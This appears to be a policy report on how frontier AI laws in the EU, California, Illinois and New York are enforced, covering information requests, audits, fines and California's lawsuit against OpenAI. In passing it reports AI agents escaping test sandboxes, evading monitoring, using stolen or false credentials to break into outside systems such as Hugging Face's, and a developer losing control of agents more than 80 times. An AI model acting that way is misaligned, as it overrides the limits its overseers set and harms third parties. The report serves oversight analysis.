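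The case for one national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a separate version for Illinois. If states set conflicting requirements, the strictest large state would in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match, which matters for judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. And a single regulator could follow a fault across banking, medicine and other industries more easily than fifty attorneys general could.

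Supporters of state action reply that there is no national rule to choose instead. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". If Congress barred state laws without passing a law of its own, developers' safety frameworks would become voluntary again. States also add enforcers. California's attorney general wrote to xAI within weeks of the first reports about Grok. He could do this under general state laws, which a ban on AI-specific laws might leave in place.

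The complaint about conflicting laws is also overstated here. Only three states have comprehensive frontier laws, and these share most of their definitions and thresholds. A developer that complies in Illinois has already done most of what California requires. This could change if more states pass their own laws, and the Illinois audit requirement shows that even closely related laws can diverge.

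So the choice depends largely on what a national law would contain. A federal law at least as strict as California's would give developers one standard without losing much protection, while a weaker one would simplify compliance at the expense of protection. A House bill that its sponsors are still working on might avoid that loss by setting a minimum and letting stricter state laws stand, an approach called "floor preemption". But someone would then have to decide which law is stricter. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, and the federal law required audits but allowed 72 hours for reports, a developer could reasonably argue that either law was stricter.

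## What regulators can find out

Clear jurisdiction is of little use to a regulator that can't learn what a developer did. Most of the evidence about a frontier model is stored on the developer's computers. Officials have six main ways to obtain it, and the table starts with those the company controls most.

| Channel | Who decides what comes out | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and model reports | The company | California, since January 2026 |
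| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The company | California's quarterly summaries |
| Requests for information | The authority picks the questions and the company writes the answers | The EU's requests since August 2026 |
| Whistleblowers and complaints | The employee or customer who reports | The EU's online reporting tools |
| Outside audits | The auditor, within the limits of what the company shows | Illinois, from 2028 |
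| The regulator's own tests | The regulator, once it has access to the model | A power of the EU's AI Office since August 2026 |

### What companies write themselves

California's SB 53 lets a large developer redact its published safety framework and model reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can therefore see that text was removed, but has to decide whether getting it is worth a dispute.

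The confidential summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services can cover models the public has never seen. They are normally due every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, which may make companies more candid.

Suppose a summary reports that a coding agent "showed no significant ability to evade monitoring". An official can't tell from this whether the company ran five tests or five hundred. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the assessment behind the summary. The attorney general could try to subpoena it under California's general investigative powers, but would first need a reason to look.

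The AI Office receives longer documents, the model reports that the EU's Code of Practice requires. These are still the company's own account, but the office can ask follow-up questions.

### The AI Office's first requests

In its first year of supervising model providers, the AI Office could request information but had no power to compel providers to supply it. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the office talked with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. An official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had shared information openly but larger ones had hesitated. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that this reluctance extended to the summary of training data, which the Act already required.

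The office's formal powers began on 2 August. The Commission said it would continue the dialogues and use the new powers where talking wasn't enough. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

More than 30 companies around the world received information requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered their security and copyright practices (Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy, so the office could put the copyright questions even to a company with a fairly modest model. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic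 risk had to answer extra questions about their heavier duties.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview reported on 9 September in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She said some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that didn't receive one may therefore have been among the more cooperative ones. It isn't public whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among these first recipients.

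In October the AI Office sent both companies questions about their models' break-ins. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the office judged these insufficient. The exact date of the questions is unclear. The German news agency dpa-AFX had reported the demand by 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). But the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel, a group of outside experts, contributed questions after a special meeting that same day. The office may have sent its questions in stages. They came at least six weeks after the August letters.

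The AI Office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety and security practices as a result. Asking about every instance was a sensible way to avoid some of the arguments over which incidents a company has to report. The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete answer, even if the Act never required it to report the incident it left out.

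By 6 December the European Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, though some press reports describe the two companies as under investigation. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model under its new powers, or a finding against any provider.

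Four months without a formal case isn't unusually slow. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened its first case against X within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect for large platforms. But that case took another two years to produce a fine.

### Refusing to answer

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. A provider that doesn't comply, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusing information or access as for breaching a provider's main duties, although Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% for such refusals.

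The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company used to EU competition law. Under that law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The AI Act doesn't treat simple requests separately, and its fining clause covers failure to comply with any request under Article 91.

The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). An interview can reveal things a legal department would leave out of a letter, such as whether engineers had warned about a weak test environment. But the grounds for a fine in Article 101 cover documents, information and access to models, not interviews. It would be hard to compel an engineer in San Francisco to talk.

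The threat of fines for incomplete answers also works only if the AI Office can tell that an answer is incomplete, which requires another source to compare it with.

### Reports from employees and customers

The EU has three reporting channels for this purpose. One of them, a whistleblower tool, opened in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of model providers can use it to write in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Anyone who used it in the first eight months had little legal protection from their employer, because that protection applied only from August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

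The other two channels are for complaints. One lets anyone report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. The other is for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Article 89 gives them the right to complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

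Anyone who complains through these two channels has to give their name. Only the whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The AI Office promises to keep complaints confidential (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)), but a developer might guess who complained from the details. A small firm that depends on one developer's model may prefer not to complain, so that it stays on good terms with the developer.

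Most of the people who know what happens inside a frontier company work in California, where EU employment protection is of little use. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't mention foreign regulators, so an engineer who reported to an EU regulator might have to rely on other laws for protection.

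Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that can reveal something neither the company nor the regulator planned to discuss. But an authority can't predict or control when they will come forward, and an employee may see only a small part of what is going on. A tip is most useful when the authority can follow it up with a precise request for documents.

### What an outside reviewer could confirm

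Auditors are more systematic than whistleblowers, but the company they audit usually hires and pays them. Companies will do so for the audits Illinois will require from 2028 and for those the White House Accord's signatories promised. A company can also influence an audit through the documents it supplies and the time it allows.

The AI Office is trying to make such reviewers more independent. Under the EU's Code, providers of models with systemic risk are supposed to involve external evaluators in testing. In July the office presented specialists from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring these evaluators. An evaluator would need expertise in the risk it tests for and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The specialists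 broadly liked the proposal but raised some concerns, and the office says its views may still change.

Financial independence will be difficult in such a small field. According to Lawfare, few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Evaluators also need access to the models, which only a few companies can give them. An evaluator that refused all payment from developers could still worry about losing that access after a harsh report.

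A developer might publish a report concluding that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who has only that report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in it. A reviewer with the full text could also see whether the published version left out anything important, such as cases in which a model evaded the company's monitoring. The developer might have a good reason to withhold those cases, since the details could help people misuse the model. But an official who read only the public version could then overestimate how well the monitoring works.

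Even the full text wouldn't show the reviewer a problem that the developer's tests had missed. And if the risk is low only because the models can't yet do much damage, a more capable model could make a reassuring conclusion outdated within months.

### Testing the model

A regulator that runs its own tests can choose the questions and see the results directly. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has received aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office can have independent experts do the evaluation. It can demand the source code and access through an API, the connection software developers use to send a model questions. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for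 documents.

Suppose a provider tells the office that its model refuses to help with attacks on power grids. With API access, the office could check this claim itself by sending the model a few thousand such requests, worded in different ways, and counting the refusals. But it would only see how the model behaves today, and would learn little about how the provider trained it or what an unreleased model can do.

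European officials had wanted this kind of access a few months before they had the power to demand it. They were most concerned about Mythos, a model Anthropic had shared with only a small group of organisations. The AI Office held discussions with Anthropic but still had no access to the model on 6 May, when the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, spoke to a European Parliament committee. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes growing frustration in Brussels, although officials sounded calmer at the hearing.

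OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led its talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new OpenAI model that could also find security flaws. He presented the offer as a way to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. Such an offer is useful for defence, but it differs from an inspection because OpenAI chose the model, the timing and the purpose, and could have withdrawn the offer if the results had embarrassed it.

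According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA. ENISA helps the EU defend itself against cyberattacks but doesn't enforce the AI Act on model providers, so the offer addressed the security concern more directly than the regulatory one.

When the US government blocked foreigners' access to Mythos in June, Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). If the Commission demanded access to a model under such a block, the company would have to break either EU or American law.

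A Commission spokesperson said in May that the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began. The EU's legal right to that access may not be clear, because Anthropic could have argued that a model it shared with a few selected partners wasn't on the EU market. The Commission could have replied that supplying even one European business put the model on the market, because the AI Act doesn't require a sale to the general public.

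The AI Office analysed Mythos without access to it, presumably from what Anthropic and others had published. Sioli told the committee that Mythos had "significant capabilities". Officials can learn that from public documents, but they can't use those documents to check whether a company has understated a danger.

### Enough people to check

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission official in late July, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. Many of them do work other than enforcement, such as promoting the use of AI in Europe. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38.

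Other published figures differ a little. Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament in June that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. These are probably counts of the same team at different times, or with and without some temporary staff, so about 40 is a fair estimate.

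Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed 38 new posts for the office and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. It would therefore be premature to count them as inspectors, although McNeil wrote that the EU was expanding the office with 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These posts are separate from the 38 people already on the safety team.

The compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, or about two for each company that received a request in August. Filling all 38 new posts would bring the total to 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, although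 a smaller developer might then go years without a serious check.

For comparison, the European Medicines Agency has roughly 900 staff and can also call on experts from national medicines authorities. OpenAI alone employs several thousand people. A regulator can have fewer staff than the company it supervises, because checking a safety test takes less work than building a model. But it needs some people who could have designed the test, and frontier companies can pay them far more than the Commission can.

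The Scientific Panel makes up for part of this. Most of its 60 experts are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. No country may have more than three members. The experts include Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whom the office has also appointed as its lead scientific adviser. The October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the panel can contribute quickly when something goes wrong. But its members serve alongside their regular jobs, so they can't replace full-time inspectors.

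The American states are harder to compare, because frontier AI is only a small part of what most of the responsible offices do. California's Office of Emergency Services spends much of its time on wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois has also assigned its frontier AI work to its emergency management agency. Such agencies know how to respond to disasters, but need different skills to judge whether a model's test results are believable.

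New York's arrangement looks stronger on paper. The Department of Financial Services, which will house the new office, has long examined banks and insurers. Large developers will pay the office's running costs, so it can grow without competing for tax money. But none of the three laws requires the responsible office to employ a minimum number of AI specialists.

### Verifying what California is told

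In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote with a dozen others. It recommends that the state trust frontier companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but require them to disclose their evidence. Government bodies would then check whether the companies' claims about risk are true and whether the practices work.

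Its case for this approach is that if governments regulate a fast-changing technology before they have good evidence, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for that evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that mainly produces information gives legislators better evidence for the next one. That only works if the information is reliable, and a company that writes its own report can leave out the evidence against it.

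The study calls on California to do three main things. The state should build the organisations and skills needed to evaluate models independently. It should make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is doubtful given the narrow reporting triggers discussed earlier. And it should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, because models' abilities could then change too quickly for quarterly summaries to keep up with. The study also treats some ordinary administrative decisions as important, including how much detail a safety framework must contain and how officials sort urgent incident reports from routine ones.

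SB 53 currently relies more on trust than on verification, since it requires no outside audit and gives officials no right to test a model. California could start to correct this without a new law by hiring specialists who know which questions to ask. One of the study's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group now works for OpenAI.

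## Penalties and lawsuits

An authority that can prove a breach still needs a penalty large enough to matter to the company. For a large frontier company, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is more than a thousand times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. California's attorney general relied on much older laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

### The maximum fines

The EU can fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so their maximum fine grows with turnover. For smaller companies the maximum is €15 million, which would be 5% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €300 million.

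California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $95,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would need to take in revenue equal to each maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum for this company | Time to earn it |
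|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About ten and a half minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | About ten and a half minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | About half an hour |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum.

The EU caps fines at a percentage of the previous financial year's revenue, which helps companies that are growing fast. If a company's revenue rose from $15 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be $450 million, or 0.9% of its current revenue. In competition cases, the Commission uses the year before its decision, not the year of the breach. If it does the same under the AI Act, a long investigation would raise the maximum for a growing company.

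Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider the breach's seriousness and duration and to keep the fine proportionate. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. In 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under that law. Their latest annual revenues at the time were about $391 billion and $165 billion, so each fine was roughly 1.5% of the maximum. The same proportion of the $1.5 billion maximum would be about $22 million, which the company in the table earns in four hours. Two cases under another law are weak evidence for predicting AI Act fines, but they show that the maximum is a poor guide to the likely fine.

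### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice that people make by comparing its costs and benefits. On this view, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if

probability of the fine × size of the fine > gain from the breach

Suppose the $50 billion company has promised to run safety tests before every release. The tests would take six weeks, and skipping them would bring in an extra $200 million in profit. If the company expects the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion, it will run the tests as long as it thinks the chance of a fine is above about 13%. If it expects a fine of $22 million, or California's $1 million, it will skip them even if it is certain to be caught.

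Delay weakens the threat further. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money would value a $1.5 billion fine due in five years at about $930 million today. The chance of a fine would then have to be above 21% to deter the company.

A small fine can still deter a company when obeying the law is cheap. If a required report would cost $100,000 to write, a $1 million fine for omitting it is a deterrent as long as the chance of paying it is above 10%. California's penalties may therefore work better at getting companies to publish required documents than at getting them to keep a promise that delays a profitable product.

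The formula also leaves out several things that discourage companies from breaking the law. A bank or hospital might drop a supplier that a court had found careless. Authorities can fine a company several times if it repeatedly breaks the rules, and each case makes them more likely to check its next release. Managers may also care about their own reputations or want to obey the law.

An order from the European Commission to withdraw a model could cost a company much more than a fine. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a three-month withdrawal of its main model could cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says this power is for serious cases. The Commission might hesitate to use it because European customers would lose access to the model.

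### From investigation to payment

Regulators have not yet fined a frontier company under the AI Act, but the enforcement of EU data protection and platform law gives some idea of how long a fine might take.

| Company and law | Case began | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, data protection (France) | May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | France's highest administrative court upheld it in June 2020 |
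| Meta, data protection (Ireland) | August 2020 | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | Meta appealed |
| X, Digital Services Act | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | X appealed |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | €500 million, April 2025 | Apple appealed |

The French case took eight months to reach a fine and another seventeen to get through the courts. It was relatively simple, since it concerned how Google told Android users about their data and got their consent to personalised advertising. The Irish case took almost three years to reach a fine, partly because other countries' regulators disagreed with Ireland's about the penalty.

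Competition cases can take even longer. The Commission began a case over Google's Android operating system in 2015 and fined the company €4.34 billion in 2018, and the appeals lasted until 2026. A company can provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while it appeals, so more than a decade can pass between the start of a case and the final payment.

Courts sometimes reduce fines. In the Android case, the EU's General Court cut the fine by about 5%. In 2020, a German court cut a fine against the telecommunications company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. The federal data protection commissioner had fined the company because its call centre gave out customer information to callers who supplied only a name and date of birth. The court agreed that 1&1 had broken the law but reduced the fine because it considered the breach minor.

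If the Commission opened a case against a frontier company in January 2027 and took as long as it did with X, it would issue the fine at the end of 2028. By then, the company might have replaced the model at issue several times. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The fine could still affect the testing of later models but would come too late to change the release that prompted the case.

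### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded companies on their Seoul promises, first publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), it claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex without keeping its own safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying risk.

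A more detailed accusation followed on 14 September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that it published no tiers for any of them. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies could choose their own rules but that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

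OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its existing practices met particular legal requirements. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and put Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity.

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI did assess the danger but used a different label. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That would help it show that it had followed its framework, but SB 53 also requires a large developer's model reports to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

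If a court agreed with the Midas Project, the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting each of the three releases as one violation would make the maximum $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would make twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million, which a company earning $50 billion a year makes in about two hours.

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so the Midas Project can publish its evidence but can't sue OpenAI for a fine under SB 53. Its work shows that outsiders can find a possible breach by comparing two public documents.

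### California's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating OpenAI for a different reason when the Midas Project published its September analysis. His office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in by 6 September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

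Bonta had already dealt with the company in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring into a for-profit business after it signed a binding agreement. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry obeyed California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). He told an industry conference that he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

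Bonta alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" his investigation and has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

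### The lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's for-profit company and the foundation that controls it on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds: the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances. It doesn't list SB 53.

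California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, lists the ways in which Bonta says OpenAI broke it:

- **Unfair conduct.** OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.
- **Deception.** OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models, and its agents used stolen or false credentials to enter other organisations' systems.
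- **Public nuisance.** The break-ins by OpenAI's models harmed or endangered the public.

The deception claim is that OpenAI's practice did not match its public statements. Bonta says the company assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. He alleges that it knew its environment was flawed, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies. None of this has yet been proved in court.

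Bonta hasn't explained publicly why he left SB 53 off the cover, but OpenAI arguably had no duty under that law to report the July incident. The Unfair Competition Law applies to business conduct in general, so Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI had released a model or that anybody was hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, still considers it a strong law but says his work on AI isn't finished.

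SB 53 could still become relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets courts treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Violating SB 53's ban on false statements about safety frameworks might qualify. Bonta could also bring a separate case over the missing risk tiers.

The lawsuit also gives Bonta new ways to get evidence. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Unlike EU officials, he can ask a court in San Francisco to make OpenAI's engineers testify.

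### What California wants from OpenAI

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also asking for civil penalties, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

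That is a four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, but a court can count far more violations under the Unfair Competition Law. If it counted only the 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, they could owe far more. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

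A court order could matter more to OpenAI than any money it had to pay. A judge might require stronger barriers around the company's test environments or outside checks on its monitoring, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed. Such an order would cover tests of unreleased models, which most duties in the frontier laws don't. But the judge would have to decide what counts as a safe test without a detailed standard in the statute, and each side's experts would probably give conflicting advice.

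The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a whole community, such as a polluting factory, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. OpenAI could argue that it fixed the problem by halting testing for two weeks and then tightening its monitoring. Bonta can point to the other incidents as evidence that the danger continues.

Local governments in California began a case against makers of lead paint in 2000, using the same doctrine. In 2014 a court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the paint from homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. So the doctrine can force an industry to pay for a danger it created, but the case against OpenAI could take many years if it doesn't settle.

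### OpenAI's reply and the other lawsuits

Drew Pusateri, who speaks for OpenAI, objected that California was singling the company out for a problem that all the large AI developers have recognised. According to Boone, he added that the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions.

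Other developers have had similar incidents, and Anthropic disclosed several of its own. That doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, since a company can't defend a false statement by showing that its competitors had the same problem. But if prosecutors mainly sue companies that disclose incidents, others may disclose less. Bonta might reply that OpenAI disclosed too little. He alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it still refuses to give a full account of the other incidents.

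Four advocacy groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents at several companies, including an agent's access to an Australian government health database. The groups want a court to halt further development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

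Private groups suing under the Unfair Competition Law have a harder task than the attorney general. They can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the conduct. A judge may also hesitate to stop a whole industry's research when the legislature has chosen a law based on disclosure.

Other states are using similar laws. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, after joining a letter from several states earlier that month (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, over harms to ChatGPT users. The state relies on its trade practices law, public nuisance and several other grounds, and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

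The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A chief executive may worry more about a personal judgment than about a fine the company can pay from a few hours' revenue. Florida would have to prove he was personally responsible for the harm, which is harder than showing that he ran the company.

Cases like these depend heavily on each attorney general's priorities, and general laws don't specify in advance which tests or barriers are good enough. OpenAI may not learn what California expected until a judge rules on whether it fell short.

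### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government can put pressure on a frontier company faster by ceasing to buy from it. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence contracts and keep its products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. The designation is meant for suppliers whose products might be used to spy on or sabotage government systems.

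The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations in separate courts because the government had made them under different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

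The designations rest on different laws, so the second ruling doesn't cancel the first. But winning one case doesn't help Anthropic much if the other designation still keeps it out of defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Critics can object that the designation punishes a company for setting safety limits. California's SB 53 depends on developers writing and keeping commitments. If a company can lose government business for refusing certain uses, its competitors have a reason to promise less. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other suppliers, since any developer that updates its models has some influence over how they behave.

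The government's position also has some merit. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how a country defends itself, and a military can't safely depend on a tool that its supplier might restrict during a conflict. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another developer. A designation goes further because it also affects Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

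The Pentagon could equally use a purchasing sanction to push companies towards more caution rather than fewer limits, by refusing to buy models whose developers hadn't tested them for dangerous behaviour.

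## Proposals to extend enforcement, and objections to them

California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic both rely on laws not written for AI developers. Several newer proposals would give authorities powers designed for frontier AI. The most detailed are bills in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and would put government evaluators inside the companies.

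Two narrower bills deal with shutdowns and lawsuits.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised in November | An order blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Refusal to approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Civil penalties, orders blocking or halting a model, liability to third parties |
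| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | An emergency shutdown order |
| CLAIM Act | Draft from October | Lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed |

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The revised version, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, leaves stronger state laws in place but doesn't yet have a Republican sponsor. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

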